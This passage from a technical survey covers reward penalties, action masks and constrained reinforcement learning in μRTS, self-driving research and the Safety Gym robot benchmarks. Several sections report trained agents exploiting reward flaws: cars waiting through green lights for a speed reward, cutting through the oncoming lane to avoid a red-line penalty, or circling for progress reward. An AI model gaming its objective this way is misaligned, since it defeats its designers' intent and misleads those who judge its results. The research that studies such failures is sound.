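The mask replaces the illegal action's score with a huge negative number before the softmax, and the other three actions share its probability. The gradient is 1 minus the action's probability for the chosen action, and minus the action's probability for every other action. An action with zero probability therefore has a gradient of zero, and the network's own score for it does not change. Huang and Ontañón also prove that the result is a correct gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with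 a constant, and both operations are differentiable, as the training method requires.

In the μRTS experiments, only two of the eight parts of a command were masked: the unit that acts and the unit to attack. So the agent could still order its worker to harvest an empty square.

### Penalties and masks on four maps

Huang and Ontañón trained every version four times, for 500,000 steps each, and averaged the returns from the last ten games of each run. They count a return of 40 as solving the task. The figures below exclude the penalties.

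| Map | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.01 | No penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

The researchers chose the penalties by trying values a factor of ten apart. On the smallest map, only the smallest penalty, a hundredth of the reward for a harvest, solved the task. On the other three maps, no penalty brought the average above 1, while masking reached 40 on all four maps without tuning. Masked agents found their first reward within about 400 steps on every map, while some agents without a mask needed about 17,000 on the 10×10 map.

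### Why the penalised agent stopped trying

The 4×4 map shows over-caution most clearly. By the end of training with a penalty of 1, the agent chose no illegal units, but it also harvested nothing. It had received its first reward after about 2,650 steps, roughly as early as the other agents without a mask. But if it was still choosing units at random until then, about 2,300 of those steps were illegal and lost it a point each. With a penalty of 0.01, it would have lost only 23 points in total. Training makes an agent less likely to repeat whatever it did before a loss, and the agent can avoid every loss by selecting its own base and ordering it to do nothing. It then stops exploring, like the courier robot that never leaves the parcel room.

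The best possible policy is the same at every penalty. An agent that harvests everything without an illegal command earns 40 whether the penalty is 0.01 or 1, and an idle agent earns 0. In theory, even the largest penalty was therefore harmless, and the failure came from training. *VAM* (2026), a study of a language model playing chess, notes that an infinite penalty would lead to the same optimal policy as a hard mask. In μRTS, however, raising the penalty on the smallest map made the trained agents worse.

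Agents with no penalty also failed on the larger maps, so over-caution does not fully explain the failures there. These agents spent nearly all of their 200 steps on illegal choices and hardly ever found a resource. The penalties mostly removed the illegal choices without increasing the harvest. However, with a penalty of 1 on the 24×24 map, agents still averaged about 50 illegal choices per game, as would happen if one run in four never selected a legal unit.

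Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identify a further reason why agents learn slowly without a mask. A neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so when training lowers an action's score where the action is illegal, the score also tends to fall where it is legal. Their main example is Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, in which the agent can descend to the next floor only from a ladder. Until it reaches a usable ladder, every attempt to descend fails. For a simplified network, they prove that the probability of descending at the first usable ladder is at most

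e<sup>−K</sup> / n,

where n is the number of actions and K is the sum of all the reductions that training has made to the score by then. The probability starts at 1/43, or about 0.023, and a K of 5.5 is enough to push it below 0.0001. In the experiment it fell that far within 50 million steps.

An illegal action in Craftax wastes a turn but carries no penalty, and the wasted turn is enough to cause the problem. K grows faster when an illegal action is much worse than the best legal one, so adding a penalty should make the problem worse.

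With enough training, however, the Craftax agents without a mask largely caught up. After a billion steps, the strongest type of network reached a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. The μRTS runs were two thousand times shorter, so part of the mask's advantage there may be that agents learn faster with it. *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Liang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the μRTS test with twice as much training. Agents given a penalty of 0.01 then earned more than 30 on the 10×10 map as well as the 4×4 map, but still did badly on the two larger ones. With a penalty of 0.1, agents made fewer illegal choices but also harvested less.

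A factory-scheduling experiment also supports masking, though it did not test a penalty. In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) compared a masked agent with one whose illegal choices the simulator replaced with random legal ones. The masked agent learned more steadily and ended with a higher reward. They left penalties out partly because a penalty would have shifted the agent's learning from scheduling to identifying legal actions.

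### What happens when the mask comes off

The main drawback of masking is that the agent doesn't need to learn which moves are illegal. When Huang and Ontañón tested their trained agents without the mask, the return fell from 40 to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the two largest. The agents made about 80 illegal choices of unit per game on the smallest map and at least 150 on the two largest. They had never learned to avoid these choices, because the mask had kept the gradient at zero. On the larger maps they still harvested far more than the penalised agents, since they had learned which legal commands earned reward.

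Later experiments found a steeper fall. When Hou and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents trained with the standard mask barely worked without it on the 4×4 map and earned nothing on the others. In Craftax, the return dropped from 45.6 to −0.9, which means the agent lost health and achieved almost nothing.

The same dependence appears with filters for continuous movement. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. A filter predicted the drone's path and corrected any unsafe command, and the agent received a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the drone's return was 212.6 out of a possible 250 with the filter and 11.2 without it. With a weight of 10, it was 210.7 either way. Higher weights led to fewer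 violations, but every version broke the limits without the filter, so a high return did not show that the drone could fly safely on its own.

One remedy is to teach the network the rules while the mask is still in place. Hou and colleagues train the masked policy to earn reward and to lower the probability the network would give illegal actions without the mask. Agents trained this way still earned roughly 30 in μRTS after the mask was removed. Another of their methods, which uses the mask to choose actions but trains the unmasked policy, did even better. Lassoued and colleagues propose a similar extra term with a fixed weight. This term is again a penalty, but it applies to the probability the network gives illegal actions, and the mask keeps the agent from ever spending a turn on one.

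Zabounidis and colleagues instead train part of the network to predict which actions are legal, and use its predictions when the real mask is unavailable. In Craftax, this agent scored 48.8 with the real mask and 43.2 with the predicted one. The predictor needs correct labels during training, so the designer must still have the rules then.

### Where the list of forbidden actions comes from

A game's rules determine which moves are illegal, but someone has to turn all of those rules into a mask. Huang and Ontañón could mask two of the eight parts of a command because those two caused the number of illegal commands to grow with the map. In *Gym-μRTS* (2021), Huang, Ontañón and colleagues turned to the full game, in which the agent must also build an army and defeat an opponent. Masking the type of action but not its details made little difference, while a complete mask improved play considerably.

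Outside games, the list of forbidden actions may be difficult or impossible to write in advance. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of a program that designs a building step by step, where checking whether one change is permissible may require an extensive simulation. They criticise penalties as a way to learn the list, because a penalty mixes a definite fact, that an action is forbidden, with rewards that vary by chance. In their alternative, the agent records each violation and never repeats it. If every attempt reveals an exact score for how permissible the action was, and the score is a weighted sum of d known features, the agent makes at most d mistakes. It still has to make those mistakes to learn, and they would be more serious on a hospital ward than in design software.

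Even a complete mask blocks only moves that the rules forbid. In the full game, Huang and colleagues gave their agents 10 points for winning, 1 for each resource harvested, 1 for each valid attack and 4 for each combat unit produced. Runs with almost the same total reward differed widely in how often they won. One of the two agent designs used legal moves to build more barracks and combat units and harvest more resources, which earned it much more reward than the other, but it won and lost about as often.

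## Crash penalties in self-driving research

In μRTS, large penalties taught agents to do nothing. Driving researchers have more often set penalties too low, so that a car earns more by crashing halfway to its destination than by staying parked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports this from an audit of the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving.

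The auditors examined ten of the papers closely. Only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details. The audit covers research practice up to 2021, not the cars that companies have put on public roads.

### Crashing or staying parked

The first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second outcome, so a sound reward function should give it the higher return. A designer can check this on paper before training anything.

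A collision appeared to be impossible in one of the ten papers, which left nine reward functions to score. Seven of them gave a higher return for crashing than for staying parked. Of the six shown in the table, only the last two favor staying parked.

| Task | Penalty for the collision itself | Return: crash halfway | Return: parked | Return: successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City route, reward per metre | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
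| City route, reward for speed | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| City route, penalty for driving slowly | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crowd task, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71, but the amounts it lists add up to −2,342, which also matches its later results.)

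Small rewards add up quickly when the agent receives them at every step. In the second task, the car receives a reward equal to its speed in km/h ten times a second. At 60 km/h, it earns 100 points, the same number it loses for hitting a pedestrian, in less than two-tenths of a second. In the fourth task, the car loses points whenever it is below its target speed, so it loses far more points by parking than by colliding.

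Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths where the papers gave none. They also left out discounting, which most of the papers used in training and which would usually make the crash look even better. At γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash 30 seconds away counts for only 5% of its penalty when the car sets off, while the first few metres of progress count almost in full. One of the seven failures involved a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards.

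### From a penalty to kilometres per crash

The second test measures how much risk a reward function tolerates. It adds a successful trip and looks for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same average return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the return. If the car succeeds more often than p, driving scores higher than parking. If it succeeds less often, it should stay where it is.

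Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 if it succeeds and −900 if it ends in a crash, and a parked car earns 0. The equation becomes 0 = 100p − 900(1 − p), so 1,000p = 900 and p = 0.9. The car makes nine successful trips for every crash. Those trips cover 90 km, and the failed one adds another 5 km because the crash happens halfway, so the reward function tolerates a crash every 95 km. In general,

kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length.

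Even with a crash penalty nine times the reward for a trip, a commuter who drove 20 km a day at this standard would crash about once every working week.

The same formula can also give the penalty needed for a chosen level of safety. If the designer wants at most one crash per 500,000 km, that distance is 50,000 trip lengths, or 49,999.5 successful trips and half a failed one. The successful trips earn 100 each, so the crash has to score about −5 million to cancel them out.

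Seven of the nine reward functions in the table favoured driving even if every trip ended in a crash. Only the last two required some level of safety. For the intersection, p was 0.83 and a trip was about 20 metres long, or one crash every 110 metres. For the crowd, p was 0.96 and a trip was 40 metres long, or one crash every 1.02 km.

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crash rates for US drivers aged 16 to 17, multiplied by 37 to account for drunkenness. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16 to 17-year-old. The strictest, for the crowd task, would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as such a driver has. This ratio is rough, because it depends on the assumed trip length and because people do not report every bump to the police, but even a hundredfold error would not change the conclusion.

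### A lenient reward can still produce a careful driver

Neither test shows that the trained cars crashed. All nine reward functions gave a successful trip a higher return than a crash, so an agent that could arrive safely had a reason to do so. A low penalty matters most when the agent lacks the skill to arrive safely, or when fog or ice makes every trip risky and the car should stay parked.

Later work shows that a trained agent can far exceed the standard its reward sets. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic in which the same network controlled every car. They gave each car its own random reward weights, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. The policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation.

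Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and published their weights. A car receives 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints. A collision at 36 km/h subtracts between 0 and 2, depending on the car's random weight. Even at the highest weight, a crash after four waypoints scores −1 and a complete trip scores 2, ignoring smaller terms. By Knox and colleagues' test, two crashes for every successful trip would be acceptable under this reward function.

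The trained cars avoided colliding in all 63 test scenes where two cars would have collided at constant speed, although the researchers still consider their collision rates too high for real roads. The penalty weight mattered mainly when it was very low. Cars with a weight below 0.1 took part in 49% of collisions, compared with the 19% expected if the weight made no difference. Cars with low weights for hitting the road edge also left the road more often, but raising that weight above 0.25 brought no improvement. The researchers suggest that beyond this point a car has little to gain from hitting the edge.

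*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) relies on lost progress to deter crashes. A full route earns 100 points, and a collision ends the episode and subtracts 1. A crash halfway therefore scores about 49, compared with 0 for staying parked, so this reward function also fails the first test. Yet the trained car hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach, an earlier driving agent, on the same benchmark. It had also trained on 30 times as much driving, so the reward may explain only part of the improvement. One weakness of the design is that the car loses less by crashing as it nears its destination. It loses 51 points if it crashes halfway along the route, but only 2 with 1% of the route left.

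### Why designers keep the penalty low, and how to raise it

Designers have reason to keep penalties small because, as in μRTS, a large one can make an agent stop attempting the task before it has learned it. Jaeger and colleagues kept their penalty at 1 for this reason.

Experiments in *DriveMind* (2025) give the defence some support. Agents that received −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise ended up at almost zero speed. Nothing rewarded them for driving, so standing still was the best possible policy. Another agent was rewarded for progress with a weight of 1 and penalised for collisions with a weight of 5, and it still often drove too conservatively.

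Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start low and rise to its true value as the agent improves. The low early penalty helps the agent learn, and once the penalty reaches its true value, the best policy is the one the designer wanted. They also suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well.

With the 10 km trip from before, the indifference formula shows how fast the penalty could rise. Driving beats parking only if the crash score is less severe than the figure in the second column:

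| Share of trips that end in a crash | Crash score at which driving and parking are equal |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | −100 |
| 1 in 10 | −900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −99,900 |
| 1 in 50,000 | about −5 million |

The penalty has to grow 50,000-fold during training, but if it grows faster than the agent improves, parking becomes the better choice again. The designer therefore needs to know the current crash rate, which is harder to measure as crashes become rare. A multiplier that adjusts automatically does not solve this problem, because it can also rise too fast.

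Knox and colleagues left testing their proposal to future work. *CORAL* (2026) takes a related approach, changing the reward weights as the car moves through increasingly hard training stages. The reward for reaching the goal also increases by 40% of its base value at each stage, so a crash penalty has to rise at least as fast, or the car will become more tolerant of risk as it learns.

### Tuning the weights by trial and error

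Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Each team trained an agent, watched it drive, changed the reward's weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied.

Weights tuned by trial and error may suit only the conditions in which the team tested them. Knox and colleagues also suspect that teams usually train the final agent for longer than the trial versions, which would give it time to find behaviour that never appeared in the trials. Trial and error also distorts comparisons between learning algorithms, because it favours the one used for tuning. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when an agent's behaviour changes the designer's view of what good driving is.

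They suggest expressing every outcome in money instead. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to weigh small risks of death against costs. At that value, a trip worth $20 to its passengers would justify a risk of death of at most 1 in 580,000. The designer would still have to price comfort, delay and obeying the law, but could defend each price separately.

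Practice had changed little by 2024. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that most of the papers they reviewed still added up separate rewards, often with hand-tuned weights. Many used the same penalty for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. The only method the reviewers found for validating a reward function was Knox and colleagues' set of checks, which they considered impractical to apply by hand to a task as complex as driving.

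In the more recent *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the agent gets 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only these terms, three arrivals offset hitting five pedestrians. The reward in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) comes closer to passing the first test. Its agent learns from 3.2-second stretches of driving, and a collision replaces everything the car earned in that stretch with −5 and cancels any credit for what might follow. A stationary car earns roughly nothing, so it scores higher than one that crashes.

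With random weights, as in the Tartu experiment, the designer doesn't have to choose a single number. But *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that the designer still has to choose the range and distribution of the weights.

### Circles, green lights and the oncoming lane

A heavier crash penalty does not discourage bad driving that causes no crash. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly and never reaches its destination. They had not seen this behavior in the driving papers, perhaps because trial and error had removed such obvious loopholes. A potential-based reward would eliminate the incentive to circle, since a full circle would earn nothing.

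The audit found a subtler problem in the racing game, where the designers rewarded the car for staying in the centre of the track, so it did not take the fastest line through bends. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a driving habit like this instead of a result. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues suggest checking for loopholes by removing only the bad behaviour from a recorded drive and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward function encourages the behaviour.

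Newer agents have also exploited flaws in their reward functions. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, whose reward function rewards the car for matching a target speed. The target speed at a red light is zero, so a waiting car gets the full speed reward at no risk. Some agents learned to wait through the green light until the next red. Most later stopped doing this, but the final policy still slowed down as it approached green lights.

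In Tartu, Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a line while the light was red. The line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so some cars went around it through the oncoming lane. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this behaviour. A constraint on the number of line crossings would not have prevented it, because a car in the oncoming lane has a cost of zero and satisfies any limit. Sisask and colleagues propose broadening the rule to cover driving through the intersection while the light is red, which would improve a penalty and a constraint equally.

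### Limits for driving agents

A constraint can replace the crash-penalty calculation. A designer who accepts one crash per 500,000 km can set a limit of 0.00002 crashes per 10 km trip without working out the figure of 5 million. But a car that stays parked also meets this limit, and training still has to estimate the crash rate, which at this level averages only one crash in 50,000 trips.

*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared five safety methods in the MetaDrive driving simulator, with twice its usual traffic. The cost was 1 for each step in which the car hit something or left the road, and the aim was a cost of zero.

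| Method | Successful trips | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that corrects single actions | 73% | 12.9 |
| Backup policy that takes over when risk is high | 78% | 14.2 |
| Lagrangian method, limit on average cost | 74% | 9.2 |
| Lagrangian method, limit in every state | 68% | 3.3 |
| Fixed penalty on cost above the limit | 73% | 4.3 |

None of the methods brought the cost close to zero. The filter did badly because it relied on a simplified, learned model of cost and looked only one step ahead. Applying the limit in every state led to the lowest cost but also the fewest successful trips. The fixed penalty was almost as safe, and its results hardly changed once the weight was large enough, as the theory of exact penalties predicts. The Lagrangian methods were sensitive to how quickly the multiplier changed.

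The Lagrangian method may work better for quantities that can be measured continuously than for crashes. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026), for example, limits how fast a racing car turns and how far it slides sideways, with a separate multiplier for each limit. Every lap provides plenty of data on both.

Limits of this kind can still cause crashes if the designer leaves something out. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) describes a toy car that learned by copying an expert driver under a limit on acceleration, which also restricted braking. The car obeyed the limit but hit more pedestrians than the expert because it could not brake hard enough. A second constraint on the distance to pedestrians addresses this, but the car may be unable to satisfy both if somebody steps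 into the road late. The designer then has to decide which one to relax. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend writing such decisions down in a *rulebook*, which ranks the rules by priority instead of weighting them.

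## Robots in the Safety Gym obstacle courses

Knox and colleagues could calculate the crash rate that a reward function allows, but not how often a trained car would crash. Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI based their case for constraints on this gap in their 2019 paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Designers have no formula for converting a desired level of safety into a penalty weight before training. They find out only after training whether the weight was too small, which leads the agent to learn unsafe behaviour, or too large, which may prevent it from learning anything.

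A fixed penalty weight also doesn't limit accidents during training, so an agent may have any number of them before it reaches a safe final policy. These accidents do no harm in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues expected more robots to learn in the real world because people are hard to simulate. They add that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which more caution brings no useful gain, and a cost limit marks that point.

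Setting a constraint does not make training safe either. Ray and colleagues call for both a constraint and an algorithm that respects it from the start of training, and they concede that standard algorithms learn about hazards only by repeatedly running into them.

### Fixed weights on simulated robots

Two earlier papers had tried fixed weights on simulated robots. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a four-legged robot called the ant for running in a wide circle that lay partly outside a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant earned high reward but incurred a very high cost. With a weight of 5, it kept its cost low but never learned to earn any reward. This change resembles the courier's switch from reckless to immobile, but the only other weight they tried was 50, and a weight between 1 and 5 might have worked.

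In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) aimed to protect the motors of six simulated robots by keeping average torque below 25%. They compared fixed weights with a Lagrangian method that changes the weight much more slowly than it changes the policy. The table gives the reward, with the torque in brackets.

| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Weight adjusted in training |
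|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94 (30.4%) | 17 (32.8%) | 12 (2.4%) | 73 (24.0%) |
| Walker | 3,364 (24.6%) | 824 (13.6%) | 266 (17.8%) | 592 (25.2%) |
| Hopper | 2,611 (31.5%) | 866 (15.7%) | 329 (14.3%) | 1,139 (26.0%) |
| Humanoid | 617 (28.6%) | 1,152 (28.5%) | 119 (30.5%) | 606 (24.3%) |
| Half-cheetah | 2,990 (37.8%) | 0 (13.9%) | −2 (13.9%) | 1,547 (26.7%) |
| Ant | 1,313 (36.7%) | 1,012 (16.6%) | 957 (16.7%) | 1,032 (15.2%) |

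A penalty weight of 0.1 worked for the ant, stopped the half-cheetah from running at all, and left the swimmer and the humanoid over the limit. A fourth weight, 0.00001, left all six robots over the limit. Tessler and colleagues explain that a robot that can earn more reward needs a larger penalty to keep it within the limit. Return also grows during training, so a weight that is right at the end may be far too large at the start.

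The adjusted weight met the limit on three robots and missed it by at most 1.7 percentage points on the others, but it was not always better than a fixed weight. On the ant, the fixed weight of 0.1 earned nearly the same reward, and on the walker it earned more with about half the torque. With no penalty, the walker still met the limit and earned almost six times as much as with the adjusted weight. The fixed weights were at least a factor of 1,000 apart, so the experiment shows that one weight does not suit every robot, but not that a careful search for fixed weights would fail.

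Tessler and colleagues prove that their method ends with a policy within the cost limit, assuming that a policy trained only to reduce cost would never get stuck above that limit. This assumption is plausible for a limit on torque, because a robot can always apply less, but it is harder to guarantee when a robot has to find its way out of a hazard.

### Eighteen courses and a limit of 25 unsafe steps

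Researchers had been testing their algorithms on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. Ray and colleagues therefore built Safety Gym, a set of simulated obstacle courses for three robots. *Point* slides and turns on a flat surface, *Car* has two driven wheels, and *Doggo* has four legs with three controls each. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing the right buttons, and pushing a box to a target. Every task has two levels of difficulty with hazards, which makes 18 courses across the three robots. Each task also has a version without hazards, for checking that the robot can learn it.

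The robots have to avoid danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random before every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a route. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with at least one unsafe contact counts as one violation. Breaking a vase while standing in a danger zone therefore counts the same as only standing there. Some of the easier courses also contain a vase or pillar that the robot may hit without a violation.

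Safety Gym lets users set the cost limit. For their tests, Ray and colleagues chose an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 2.5% of the robot's time. They also recorded the *cost rate*, the share of all training steps that were unsafe. A rate of 0.025 means that training episodes met the limit on average, but a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe policies can have the same rate as a steady one.

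### How CPO computes an update

Ray and colleagues tested the Lagrangian method against Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm from the 2017 paper. CPO builds on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits each update to a small change in the policy because estimates from the old policy become unreliable for a very different one.

CPO first runs the current policy and measures its average cost, J<sub>C</sub>. From the same episodes it estimates two gradients: g, which shows how return changes as the network's parameters change, and b, which does the same for cost. It then looks for the change in parameters, Δ, that solves a small problem:

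maximise g·Δ, subject to (J<sub>C</sub> − d) + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ Δ·HΔ ≤ δ.

The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the limit d. The second keeps the change in the robot's behaviour within δ, using the matrix H to calculate that change from the change in parameters.

Suppose a robot averages 24 unsafe steps per episode and the limit is 25. If the update that raises return fastest would add 3 unsafe steps, CPO instead chooses the best update that adds no more than 1. If the robot averages 40 unsafe steps and no permitted update can remove the 15 excess steps, CPO makes the update that reduces unsafe steps fastest, regardless of reward. In both cases, it checks the update against the collected episodes and shrinks it if the predictions do not hold.

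When CPO solves this problem, it also calculates a multiplier that sets how heavily cost counts against reward in that update. CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch each time, whereas the Lagrangian method slightly adjusts the previous one. CPO therefore avoids carrying over a multiplier that has become too high or too low because the policy changed.

Achiam and colleagues prove that one CPO update can leave the discounted cost above the limit by at most

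√(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. This guarantee can be very loose. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it comes to 1,400 × ε. If ε is 0.1, the permitted excess is 140, although a cost of 1 at every step adds up to only 100 after discounting. Achiam and colleagues also describe a stricter update that would never break the limit if all its estimates were exact, but it would change the policy too slowly to be practical.

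CPO did better in the tests than this worst case suggests. It kept all the robots close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often went over or stayed too far under. Under the Lagrangian method, the ant stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the simplest robot safe but could greatly reduce its return.

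### Safe robots that did little

The Safety Gym results, two years later, were the opposite. Ray and colleagues scored each algorithm relative to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common training method that here took no account of unsafe steps. A return of 0.5 is half of PPO's return, and a violation of 0.5 means the robot exceeded the limit by half as much as PPO did. If PPO averages 125 unsafe steps on a course, it exceeds the limit of 25 by 100, so a violation of 0.593 means about 84 unsafe steps and one of 0.026 means about 28.

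| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

Both Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost at least two-thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return but exceeded the limit on almost every course. Ray and colleagues, one of whom had also led the work on CPO, note that this contradicts the 2017 result. They blame CPO's approximations, which they suspect were good enough only for easier tasks. They had also left out the 2017 version's safety margin, which added the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

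The averages hide large differences between the robots:

| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian: return, violation | TRPO-Lagrangian: return, violation | CPO: return, violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348, 0.054 | 0.565, 0.014 | 1.005, 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373, 0.004 | 0.374, 0.022 | 0.794, 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0, 0.021 | 0.054, 0.019 | 0.552, 1.065 |

PPO-Lagrangian made the Doggo robot nearly as safe as the limit required, but its return was 0.0. Doggo learned to walk and complete its tasks when it had no constraint, and simpler robots still earned a fair return under a constraint. The method failed when a robot had to learn to walk and avoid hazards at the same time. A constrained agent can therefore be as over-cautious as one with an oversized penalty. The cause may also be the same, since the multiplier can grow large before the robot has learned any behavior whose reward outweighs the penalty,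 but Ray and colleagues did not test this.

A robot can have a return below 1 without being too cautious, because hazards often lie between it and its goal, and even the best safe policy may have to take detours. Nobody knows how high that policy's return could be. Ray and colleagues also tuned the algorithms by hand, trained each one only three times per course, and warned that each might not have been at its best.

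The Safety Gym benchmark did not include agents trained with a fixed penalty. Its results compare constrained methods with each other and with methods that had no safety measure, so they do not test whether constraints work better than a fixed penalty.

### Why the multiplier swings, and how to damp it

When Stooke and colleagues tried the plain Lagrangian method on Safety Gym courses, the cost swung or overshot on most of them. This happens because the multiplier reacts late, as described earlier. The multiplier peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit and is lowest just as the cost rises back to it, so the two curves are a quarter of a cycle apart.

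The two terms that Stooke and colleagues added turn the update into a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

multiplier = max(0, K<sub>P</sub> × excess + K<sub>I</sub> × accumulated excess + K<sub>D</sub> × latest rise in cost).

The excess is the measured cost minus the limit. Setting K<sub>P</sub> and K<sub>D</sub> to zero gives the plain Lagrangian method. The table shows what the proportional term adds for the hospital robot, which has a limit of 5 close seconds. It uses the measured costs from the earlier example, with K<sub>I</sub> and K<sub>P</sub> both at 0.05 and K<sub>D</sub> at zero.

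| Update | Measured cost | Plain multiplier | Multiplier with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.05 | 0.90 |

With the proportional term, the multiplier reacts strongly at once and is already falling at the second update, while without it the multiplier is still rising. In a real run, the costs would change too. Stooke and colleagues, following a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr, compare training to a moving weight on a spring, with the proportional term adding friction. The derivative term responds only when cost is rising, so it can raise the multiplier before the robot reaches the limit.

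Making the plain multiplier adjust faster also stops the swings, but in one test with Doggo, doing so lowered the robot's return. The multiplier jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, which repeatedly kept the robot from learning its task. With the proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the return stayed high over a wide range of settings.

Stooke and colleagues also addressed what happens when a designer changes the scale of the reward without adjusting the weight on the cost. If all rewards grow tenfold, the correct multiplier does too. They rescaled the cost gradient so that reward and cost affect learning equally when the multiplier is 1. A Point robot then learned in almost the same way whether they divided its rewards by ten, left them unchanged or multiplied them by ten. A designer could use the same rescaling with a fixed penalty.

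The combination of high reward and low cost was better than any result in the 2019 benchmark. However, the Doggo tests that Stooke and colleagues describe in most detail allowed 50 to 200 unsafe steps per episode, so they do not show that damping lets Doggo earn reward at a limit of 25, where it had earned none.

A limit in every state makes the swings worse, because a neural network then has to supply a multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* damps them with a squared penalty on violations, which takes effect immediately, while the multiplier is still catching up. It also calculates a target for each state,

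target = max(0, current multiplier + ρ × expected future violation),

where ρ is the weight of the squared penalty, and trains the network to reproduce these targets as it would learn any other set of examples. In the paper's experiments, this gave steadier training and better results on both safety and return than earlier methods. The paper also observes that PID control often does no better than the plain update in practice.

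### How a tuned fixed weight compares

A fair comparison between penalties and constraints requires a well-tuned penalty. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues tuned the penalty on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a later benchmark of the same kind. Four were navigation tasks for the Point robot. In the other four, a robot had to run as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, ten times each. They picked the weight that best matched a given cost limit and compared it with the plain multiplier update and a PID version. The study took 2,480 training runs.

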